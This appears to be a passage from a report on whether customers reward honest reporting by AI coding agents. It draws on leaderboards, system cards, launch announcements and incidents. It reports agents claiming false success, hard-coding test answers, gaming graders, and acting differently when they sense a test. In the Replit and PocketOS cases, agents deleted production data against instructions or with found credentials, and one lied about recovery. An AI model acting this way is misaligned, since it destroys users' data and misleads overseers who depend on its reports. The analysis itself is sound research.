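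In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index that counts such reports against the agent. The index covers three failures: acting beyond the user's request or permissions, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming a task is complete when it is not ("deceptive completion"). The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not.

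Different models lead the coding and alignment rankings. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on more than a million sessions up to November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 was first by 107 points. In the first Alignment Index, several OpenAI models ranked near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The comparison is rough because the dates and possibly the model versions differ, but a buyer who consulted both rankings could have to choose between capability and honesty.

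The user of the invented agents A and B could not tell that B was honest. A published index supplies that kind of information, and some people say they would use it. In May 2026, before the index existed, the blogger fargento wrote in *The missing column* that they would prefer "a lower-capability but more trustworthy model" if a simple measure of trustworthiness were available. A better test would be whether models gain users after doing well on the index.

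Arena has a commercial interest in this question. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. Its decision to measure false completion suggests it expects customers to care about it. Arena may also have wanted publicity, since it released the index on the day it announced a $200 million investment.

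### What Cursor measures

Companies that sell coding agents can observe far more user choices than any arena can. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own Composer models, has published an unusual amount about what it measures. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes public benchmarks for testing mainly whether code works, when developers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent behaves during a session.

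Cursor therefore trained Composer 2 with additional rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and not finishing it. It also tests whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question, follows the user's rules and copes with interruptions. Cursor evidently thinks its customers care whether the agent does only what they asked. The tests it lists do not check whether the agent's final message is true.

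One part of the training could even work against full reports. To make the model quick on easy requests, Cursor subtracts a penalty from its reward:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)<sup>1−*q*</sup> − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* combines several kinds of effort, including the number of tool calls and the length of the final message, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort adds about (1 + *kx*)<sup>−*q*</sup> to the penalty, so the penalty grows fastest when the model has done little. On a short task, running one more test and adding a sentence about what remains unchecked both reduce the reward. The test may make up for this by improving the code, which the sentence doesn't do. Rewards for good communication could offset the penalty for the sentence, but Cursor does not report how the penalty affected honesty.

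Cursor has also published the result of an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer 1.5 on users' reactions, with a new version ready as often as every five hours. In the A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error. Users may have been happier because the agent was faster. The published results don't include how many customers stayed.

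Each of these measures can detect some false success claims, but at different times.

| Measure | When a false success claim counts against the agent | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | The failure appears while the voter is trying the result | Minutes |
| Approval or praise | The user has already noticed the failure; otherwise the claim helps the agent | End of the task |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user notices and complains | Within about an hour at Cursor, or never |
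| Edit stays in the code | Someone later removes or rewrites the faulty code | Days to months |
| Customer retention | The user connects enough trouble with the agent to leave | Months |
| Comparison of the report with the session log | The log contradicts or does not support the claim | At once |

Only the last measure would catch an agent that wrote correct code but falsely claimed to have tested it, unless the user happened to ask. By contrast, users react to speed immediately.

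Models can also learn to exploit these measures. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". That is true of failures users can see, but training on complaints could reward a false report that prevents one. Cursor does not report that this happened, but the incentive exists in any system that learns from users' immediate reactions.

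Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents work for hours and users judge complete results. Users would then more easily notice failures that affect the whole result, but each report would also cover more work that nobody watched.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The best-known case of users' ratings favoring a less truthful model comes from chat. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that previously limited flattery.

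The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study, also of chat, found the same pattern in people's ratings. Its two experiments had 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

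These results apply only partly to coding, because a developer can run the program and see it fail, while someone who asks an AI model about a quarrel has no such test. Flattery doesn't fix broken code, and in the session records, users who catch a false report are often annoyed.

A developer who asks whether code is secure, or whether it handles unusual inputs, is in much the same position as the person in the quarrel. A confident answer is pleasant to read, and its errors may not show up for months. So raters are most likely to reward false reports when the work is slow to check.

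False reports may also be harder to expose than ChatGPT's flattery, which was visible in ordinary conversations and which the public noticed within days. Each user would have to discover a false claim about tests on their own.

### AI judges that reward confidence

Companies and researchers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' work, because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, built an automatic version of their arena in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces the human voters. These judgments influence which agents rank highly and, when companies train on them, how agents behave, but they don't show what people want.

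In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether AI judges can recognize false success claims. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which software checks whether the agent actually changed a booking or issued a refund. Advani gave five judges 295 recorded runs under several sets of instructions. Each judge's score was how often it rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a real success, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 64%. Giving the judges the full specification of the correct outcome did not help.

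Confident language misled the judges. Advani also paired failed runs in which the agent admitted failure with failed runs in which it claimed success. The judges rated the honest run as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs. A company that trained an agent on these verdicts would teach it to sound successful, even if no customer had asked for that.

Advani found a similar weakness on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate personal apps such as email and shopping. Those agents recorded success or failure in a database instead of writing a closing message. The judges saw only the sequence of actions. They tended to treat longer sequences as successful and did little better than guessing.

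On tau2-bench, when each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a simple detector based on word statistics found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the detector's alarms were wrong, and it worked less well on types of customer service it had not been trained on.

The study's judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Newer judges probably do better, especially if they have to check each claim against the log, as the detector Yang's team built does.

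Advani did not test human users, who may react differently. AI judges often disagree with people about code. In BigCodeArena, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human votes 54.6% of the time when it saw only the code and 63.8% when it also saw the results of running the code. Arena found that AI judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick those responses.

In the same study, the share of failed tau2-bench runs in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If coding agents differ as much, users have a real choice between more and less honest agents, but a blind vote or a standard benchmark score would hardly reveal the difference.

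### How to put a price on honesty

No published experiment appears to have made developers choose between honest reporting and speed, price or capability in a coding agent. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked 56 experienced developers to assess 33 possible settings. They particularly wanted to see confidence scores and set confidence thresholds, but they didn't have to give anything up for these features. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) asked users to rank qualities such as speed, correctness, privacy and security, but honest reporting was not on the list. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."* (2025) examines user reviews, in which people often gave price and features as reasons to adopt or abandon an assistant.

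A suitable experiment would show developers pairs of agents that differ in several ways at once, such as success rate, price, speed, number of unrequested changes and the share of failures the agent admits. The share of failures admitted is a better measure of honesty than the share of "done" reports that are true, because an agent that always reports "done" would look more honest on the second measure just by succeeding more often.

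Researchers could then use much the same formula as the arenas, but calculate each agent's strength from its features. In an invented example, strength might be 0.05 × success rate + 0.008 × share of failures admitted − 0.02 × monthly price in dollars, with both rates in percent. Admitting all failures instead of none would then be worth $40 a month, or 16 percentage points of success. If two agents cost the same, price can be left out of the comparison. Agent A (80% success, no failures admitted) would have a strength of 4.0 and agent B (70% success, all failures admitted) 4.3, so about 57% of developers would choose B.

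People can overstate how much they would pay when the question is hypothetical, so participants should have to work with the agent they choose, preferably on their own projects and with some of their own money. The tasks should also vary in how long they take to check. If developers reason as the invented example assumes, they should pay more for honesty when checking takes longer.

An arena could run a simpler version by comparing each agent's report with the session log and showing the result to a random half of the voters before they vote. If honest agents won more often among those voters than among the rest, that would be good evidence that people want honest reports but usually can't recognize them. If the two groups voted about the same way, voters would seem to care mainly about the app they were shown, though they might still choose differently for software they had to maintain.

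## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later launches: test cheating, sales and advertising

Arena voters usually can't tell which model reports honestly, but buyers sometimes learn this from the model's developer. AI companies publish system cards, which are technical reports on how they built and tested a model. In February 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes cheated on tests. A year later, the company was advertising honesty as a reason to use a new model. Launch announcements and system cards show how prominently companies feature honest reporting, but they give much less information about why customers buy.

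### Code that passed the tests without solving the problem

A developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests usually wants a program that works in general. Anthropic found that 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code that worked only for the particular tests, which is called special-casing. Most often, the code returned the values the tests expected. If a test checked that a $100 order came to $108 with tax, the code might return 108 for that order without calculating any tax. In other cases, the model changed the test to match its code's output.

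The model typically tried to write a general solution first, running the tests and debugging the failures, and usually took the shortcut only after several attempts had failed. It was most likely to do this when the tests contradicted one another or when unusual inputs were hard to handle with general code.

Special-casing is a failure of capability because the problem remains unsolved. It also leads to a false report if the agent presents the result as a fix. If the agent admits that it hard-coded the expected answers, its report is honest and the user knows not to rely on the code.

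Anthropic says user testing missed the problem because it was infrequent in normal use. Many customers probably never encountered it, and others may have accepted special-cased code without noticing. Unrequested changes are easier to see. Some of the developers Kumar and colleagues watched in early 2025 had to reject them, but the study was too small to show how common these complaints were among 3.7 Sonnet's customers.

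### Use of 3.7 Sonnet after the disclosure

At least one well-informed reviewer recommended the model anyway. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* opens its summary with "It is a good model, sir," even though the review has a section on the model's excessive focus on passing tests.

The first METR trial provides some evidence of use in the first half of 2025, when most of its developers worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Most kept using Cursor afterwards, but they could have switched to another model, and the results don't separate Claude 3.5 from 3.7.

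Anthropic prospered in the following year. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* reports a 2026 funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. A valuation reflects everything investors expect from a company, so it is weak evidence of demand for one early model. The test cheating did not ruin Anthropic, but customers who stayed may not have known about it, may have expected to catch it in review, or may have thought the model's other abilities were worth the risk.

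### The Claude 4 launch and its 65% figure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. A chart near the top of the announcement showed both models ahead of their rivals on SWE-bench Verified. CalcSnippets lists the scores as 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic addressed cheating later, in a section on model improvements, after tool use and memory. It said both models were 65% less likely than 3.7 Sonnet to use "shortcuts or loopholes" to complete tasks.

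Anthropic based the figure on agentic tasks that are particularly susceptible to shortcuts, so it doesn't show how often a customer would encounter one in ordinary work. It is also a relative figure. A fall from 40% to 14% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both reductions of 65%, but only the first would make much difference to most users. The figure measures whether the models took shortcuts, not whether they admitted to them.

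Anthropic's accompanying *System Card* (2025) included a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Tasks that can't be completed legitimately are useful for testing honesty, because the right response is to report that they can't be done. But the card initially contained incorrect numbers for this test. Anthropic published the correct ones in August and fixed the card in September, so customers had the wrong results for more than two months.

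Even accurate results reach only the people who look for them. In a May 2025 chat among users of Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, one participant quoted the system card's passage on 3.7 Sonnet's shortcuts (Lean community, 2025). That participant, who had spent years answering questions on OpenAI's developer forum, described having to urge people there to read system cards.

Any growth in sales after the launch could have had several causes, because customers who moved from 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 got better coding, tool use and memory along with fewer shortcuts. They might have valued fewer shortcuts simply because more of their problems got solved.

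### Honesty as a selling point: Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic emphasized honesty much more in the launch of Claude Opus 4.8, about a year after Claude 4. It still began the announcement with benchmarks, but then called honesty "one of the most prominent improvements". Early testers found that the model pointed out more of its uncertainties and made fewer claims it couldn't support. In Anthropic's evaluations, it was about a quarter as likely as Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned.

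This claim is much closer to honest reporting than the 65% figure, because it concerns what the model tells the user about its work. But its practical value again depends on how often the older model failed to mention flaws. Suppose an agent writes flawed code on 25 of every 100 tasks. If the share of flaws it leaves unmentioned falls from 40% to 10%, users encounter 2.5 hidden flaws per 100 tasks instead of 10. If the share falls from 4% to 1%, they encounter 0.25 per 100 tasks instead of 1.

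The Next Web called honesty the headline improvement, and Simon Willison, a developer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage about it at length. In a personal newsletter, scoshap dismissed the gains in speed, price and intelligence as familiar and called honesty "the real story". These reactions are good evidence that some developers find honesty appealing, but they date from around the launch, before anyone could know whether honesty would affect what customers bought.

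Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro also rose from 64.3% to 69.2%, according to scoshap, and its fast mode became three times cheaper than on earlier models. Anthropic kept the regular price at $5 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $25 per million output tokens, so customers didn't have to decide whether to pay more for the improvement in honesty.

### A more expensive model that hallucinated more

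Customers did face something like that decision a few weeks later, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, at twice the price of Opus 4.8. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), opened with Fable 5's lead on nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic had tested. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed.

Fable 5 was not clearly more honest than Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged the two roughly comparable in alignment, or how far a model behaves as its makers intend. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the *System Card* pointed out that Fable 5 hallucinated (presented invented information as fact) more than Opus 4.8, despite the earlier model's "honesty upgrade".

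A model can hallucinate about the world and still report accurately on its own work. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, cites a result on page 155 that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement, but Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line, so the comparison doesn't show whether Fable 5 was more honest than Opus 4.8. The rates also come from a test rather than ordinary sessions, so they can't be compared with the rate Yang and colleagues found in real work reports.

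The system card also covered Anthropic's internal use of the model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the six recurring kinds of failure found in 886 real sessions. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts and bypassed safety restrictions. A low rate of dishonest summaries in a test evidently doesn't rule out such problems in daily work.

Some users had a better experience. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes the creator of Claude Code, who found Fable 5 to be the first model that verified it had really fixed a problem "before declaring victory", and so trusted it more with complex work. Praise from an Anthropic employee is weak evidence of what customers think, but it describes the benefit of honest reporting well.

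Fable 5 may be the clearest case of developers choosing a model that did worse on a published measure of honesty. The early adopters Hua studied used Fable 5 for most of their pull requests until the export directive cut off access. They could have used a cheaper model that hallucinated less, so they presumably wanted Fable 5 for its capability or were curious about it. After access returned, most of their pull requests no longer named it, but Hua's data can't show whether the reason was price, hallucinations or satisfaction with Opus 4.8.

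Developers faced a similar choice with the next Opus model, Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it was more prone to hallucinations than Fable 5 but describes it as a welcome update for most developers' purposes. Opus 5 was also cheaper. The reviewer evidently thought most developers would accept more hallucinations for a lower price, though this is a recommendation, not sales data.

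Customers can't always trade capability for honesty in this way, because the two often improve together. Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found it less aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. A customer who pays extra for one of those models may get a more honest agent without looking for one.

### What companies advertised in autumn 2026

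More recent announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI also give capability the most space, although all of them mention safety or alignment.

| Launch | What comes first | Claim about honesty, scope or alignment | Figure given with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, May 2025 | Coding and benchmarks | Fewer shortcuts | 65% less likely than 3.7 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | Benchmarks | Flags uncertainties and makes fewer unsupported claims | About four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws unmentioned |
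| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Intelligence and alignment, then benchmarks | "Best aligned" model | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Performance and cost | Much less likely to exceed the limits it has been given | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Technical achievements | "Keeps itself honest on long runs" (product page) | None |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is unusual in mentioning alignment in its first sentence. It then reports results such as 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the alignment claim in an interview, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. "Aligned" covers many kinds of behavior, so the word alone could not tell a customer whether Astra was less likely to claim that untested code worked.

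Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) opens by presenting the model as equal to Fable 5.1 for most purposes and 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. The second paragraph covers outside testing and the model's strong results on an alignment audit. The improvement in scope discipline appears further down, under safety.

One example listed under performance also concerns scope discipline. When Anthropic asked for shorter load times across a web app, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 achieved less and also changed how the app behaved. Anthropic evidently expects customers to see an unwanted change as a flaw in the work. Customers may therefore value scope discipline even if they say they want a model that does the job properly.

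The testers' accounts in the same announcement focus on capability. One completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, and another gave Opus 5.5 the highest score for a game because of its graphics and polish. News coverage had a similar focus. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) led with benchmarks and price, and *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) listed performance, accuracy and price as what matters most to heavy users.

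Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements such as large software migrations and the design of three working electronic devices. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, says the model stays honest by "flagging results that don't reproduce". This is a specific and useful kind of honest reporting, but none of the 14 benchmarks on the page measures it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the system card has separate sections on impossible tasks and on honesty, but the product page includes no results from either.

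### Clearer reports and more truthful ones

Several launches did advertise better communication. Oberoi reports that Opus 5.5 communicates better than Opus 5, whose communication had concerned users. Testers also found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models. In a statement published by OpenAI, an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, praised GPT-6 Astra's reports as "clearer and more concise".

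These comments suggest that customers read what agents write and care about its quality. But a clear report can still be false. "Fixed and tested" is shorter and easier to read than an explanation of which cases the agent did not test. A company that trained its models only for clarity could please the customers who complained while making omissions more common. None of the comments describes this, and a clearer report may also make a false claim easier to spot.

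### How far to trust the published results

The honesty results in system cards come mainly from the companies that sell the models, and the models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioral audit and found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its reports to customers will be less honest than the audit suggests. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size or direction.

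The commenter on Hacker News described a related finding that Fable 5 sometimes changed its behavior to satisfy a suspected grader and presented a shortcut as good engineering practice. Such a shortcut would be harder to catch than 3.7 Sonnet's, which a developer could find by seeing the expected answers written into the code.

Anthropic publishes results that could hurt sales, which makes its favorable ones more believable. For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 rated the risk from misaligned behavior "low," up from "very low," after the company disclosed incidents involving its models. At launch, though, Anthropic promoted lower costs and new safeguards for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described this as a possible new pattern, in which companies respond to customers' concerns as well as making models more intelligent.

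### Do companies advertise what buyers pay for?

Space in an announcement is limited, so its contents are some evidence of what the company thinks will attract customers. By that measure, capability and cost matter most to customers, and honesty matters enough to mention. The Opus 4.8 launch is the best evidence of demand for honesty. Anthropic could have left the result in the system card, but it put honesty near the top of the announcement and began with what early testers had noticed.

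Anthropic advertised honesty less prominently in later launches, which might suggest that it had not brought in many customers. But later models may have had a smaller improvement in honesty to report, and new capabilities may have made better news.

Companies also have reasons to advertise honesty that are unrelated to customers' preferences. Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after it called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and Anthropic mentioned this just before describing the alignment results. Politicians and regulators were probably among the intended readers. OpenAI had to repair its reputation. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the launch followed an embarrassing attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic says it trains all its models to be honest, so it would presumably continue even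 if customers didn't care.

The advertised figures also make it hard for customers to reward the more honest company. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's product page gives 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But both of Anthropic's advertised honesty figures compare a Claude model with an earlier one. Customers can use them to decide whether to upgrade, but not whether to choose Anthropic over OpenAI or Google. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared system cards from all three companies, but its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not how honest the models are.

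Prices provide better evidence of demand for speed than for honesty. Anthropic charges twice the regular price for Fable 5.2's fast mode, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, so customers who turn it on are willing to pay for speed. None of these launches offered more truthful reports at a higher price. A company would have trouble selling that option because it would be admitting that its regular reports were less truthful.

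## The Replit database deletion of July 2025: false reports and the business that followed

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin's company and then wrongly told him that he could not recover it. Lemkin described the episode on X as it happened, and he kept using the product afterwards. Replit's revenue grew about fivefold in the ten months after June 2025. At first sight, neither Lemkin nor Replit's other customers seem to have cared much about honest reporting.

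### From prototype to deleted database

Replit lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language, a practice many call vibe coding, and hosts the finished app and its data. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies. He set out to build a working app on Replit in 30 days.

Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent had generated fake reports, invented people, and begun overwriting real database entries with fake ones. Lemkin kept using it. In a July 17 post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he wrote "I'm not even mad about it" after calculating that he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and was on course to spend $8,000 a month.

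He then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the production database, which held live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent's messages. In one, the agent said that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it, without mentioning that the agent itself had done so. It later admitted breaking the project's written rule against making changes without permission.

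Lemkin also accused the agent of falsely claiming that tests had passed. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that he found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. On July 19, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

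### The deletion and the false reports

The agent exceeded its scope by deleting the database, and would have done so even if it had reported the deletion at once. An honest report could not have prevented the deletion, but it would have told Lemkin what had happened and pointed him to the rollback. The false statement that the data could not be recovered could have done more lasting harm than the deletion itself, because Lemkin might have believed it and started again from nothing, giving up data he could have restored.

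Lemkin could have checked the claim fairly easily. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. He told Fortune (2025) that he now knew that all AI "lies", and that next time he would challenge what the agent told him.

The false claim about recovery also seems to have spread. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. The OECD's AI-written summary, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss. It also describes the invented data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, although according to Gil the agent had been inventing data for days before it.

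Much of this rests on the word of one user, Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. SFist (2025) reports that the company also confirmed the recovery and attributed the agent's false claim to hallucination. The fake data, the false test results and the exact terms of the freeze come from Lemkin's posts and from what TechTarget calls apparent screenshots. Some details vary between accounts. SaaStr writes that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change the code, but The Register quotes his remark about the eleven warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people.

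The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is even weaker evidence. It gave this explanation afterwards, in reply to questions, and its other statements that week were often false. According to Lemkin, even its letter of apology left out the worst facts.

### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" on July 20, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced several changes to the product, which SaaStr later described in more detail.

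| Change | Effect on scope or damage | Effect on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and production | Mistakes during development no longer reach live data | None |
| Better checkpoints and one-click restore | Users can undo more of what the agent does | None, but a false claim that data is lost does less harm |
| Planning-only mode | Users can discuss ideas while the agent is unable to change anything | None |
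| Agent consults Replit's documentation | Agent can suggest a rollback after a mistake | Probably fewer false statements about what Replit can do |

Of these changes, only access to documentation was likely to make the agent's statements more accurate, and only about what the documentation covered. An agent that has read the manual can still claim that a failed test passed. To catch such a claim, Replit would have had to compare the agent's reports with its logs, as the detector built by Yang's team does. The changes also did not fully prevent the agent from acting outside its instructions. SaaStr noted that users still could not enforce a code freeze, and Lemkin had reported on July 20 that the agent broke another one within seconds.

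Lemkin replied to Masad's announcement with "Mega improvements - love it!" His main complaint had been about lying, yet the changes he welcomed were mostly limits on damage. He may have cared more about his data than about the agent's honesty. But a customer who has just learned to doubt an agent's reports also has good reason to want a separate database, because it protects live data whether or not the agent tells the truth. The respondents who told Wu and colleagues that they would give agents more autonomy if they could undo mistakes had a similar preference.

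Replit now charges for part of this protection. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's price tracker, *Replit*, listed 28-day database rollbacks as a feature of the $95-a-month Pro plan but not the $20 Core plan. Replit evidently thinks it can sell the ability to undo an agent's work, but Pro also includes more powerful models and more credits, so its sales would not show what customers pay for rollbacks alone.

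### Why Lemkin stayed

On the day he reported the deletion, Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it again the next day. By July 22 he had tried a competing product and decided to stay with Replit, though he described himself as "not loyal to the company and not even a fan". According to Athrappully, Lemkin said he stayed because he knew Replit better than the alternatives and didn't expect them to be much better.

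Most people in the earlier evidence may not have known how often their agents misreported, but Lemkin did. His choice is evidence that a user can know an agent is dishonest and still find it worth using. It does not show that he would have turned down an honest agent, because he believed that all AI misleads its users.

His spending before the deletion is harder to discount. He had already found fake reports and invented people when he wrote that he didn't mind paying thousands of dollars a month. At that point he enjoyed how fast he could build things, and the false reports had not yet caused any serious loss.

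Later in 2025, Lemkin wrote a post about his first 125 days of vibe coding (SaaStr, 2025). He reported that SaaStr had built more than ten apps on Replit, which people had used over 750,000 times. He praised the agent's memory of his projects and how it worked through ideas with him. He blamed his early trouble on an overly complex first app and an immature agent, and didn't mention the false reports. A customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, presents him as a success and says Replit saves SaaStr more than $200,000 a year.

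By then Lemkin was more than an ordinary customer. He wrote the 125-day post after giving a presentation at Replit, and in May 2026 Replit was a top-tier sponsor of SaaStr's annual conference. His later praise is therefore weaker evidence of what customers prefer than his decision in the week of the deletion, when he was openly angry with the company.

### Replit's growth before and after

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimated Replit's annualized revenue at $106 million in June 2025, the month before the deletion. *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) gives the firm's later estimates. The averages in the last two columns are calculated from these estimates.

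| Period | Annualized revenue | Average increase per month | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to June 2025 | $16 million to $106 million | $15 million | 37% |
| June to end of 2025 | $106 million to $300 million | $32 million | 19% |
| End of 2025 to April 2026 | $300 million to $525 million | $56 million | 15% |

The company's own figures are similar. SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint* cites Masad's announcement that annualized revenue had passed $100 million in June 2025. In September, Replit reported $150 million and raised $250 million at a $3 billion valuation, according to TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*. It raised another $400 million at a $9 billion valuation in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). The number of users rose from about 40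 million in mid-2025 to over 50 million by March 2026, according to Data Phoenix. Replit said that month that it was on track for $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026.

In dollars, Replit's revenue grew twice as fast in the six months after June 2025 as in the six months before, but its percentage growth rate fell by half. Neither comparison shows how the deletion affected revenue, because fast-growing companies usually slow down in percentage terms as they get larger, and nobody knows how much Replit would have earned without the deletion.

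The whole market was also growing quickly. Rojas (2026), in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*, reports that Cognition's valuation tripled between May and December 2026, much as Replit's had between September 2025 and March 2026. In a market like that, a company can lose many customers over false reports and still grow, because new customers arrive faster than old ones leave.

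Replit had about 175,000 paying customers in mid-2025, and few of them are likely to have lost a production database. Lemkin's post about his case had almost 2.5 million views within days, but people could also read that he had his data back and that Replit was fixing the problem. The figures don't include anyone who decided not to sign up after reading the post.

Customers may also stay because leaving is difficult. In Sacra's interview *Product & engineering at Replit on its evolving user segments*, someone who worked at Replit says that hosting, databases and domain names bought through the company help keep users on the platform. Revenue is an especially poor measure of satisfaction when a company charges by use. The hours Lemkin spent getting the agent to correct its own work probably added to his bill before the refund.

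### PocketOS in 2026: a deletion followed by an admission

In a similar deletion in April 2026, the agent, unlike Replit's, gave a largely accurate account of what it had done. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. As Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did this with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

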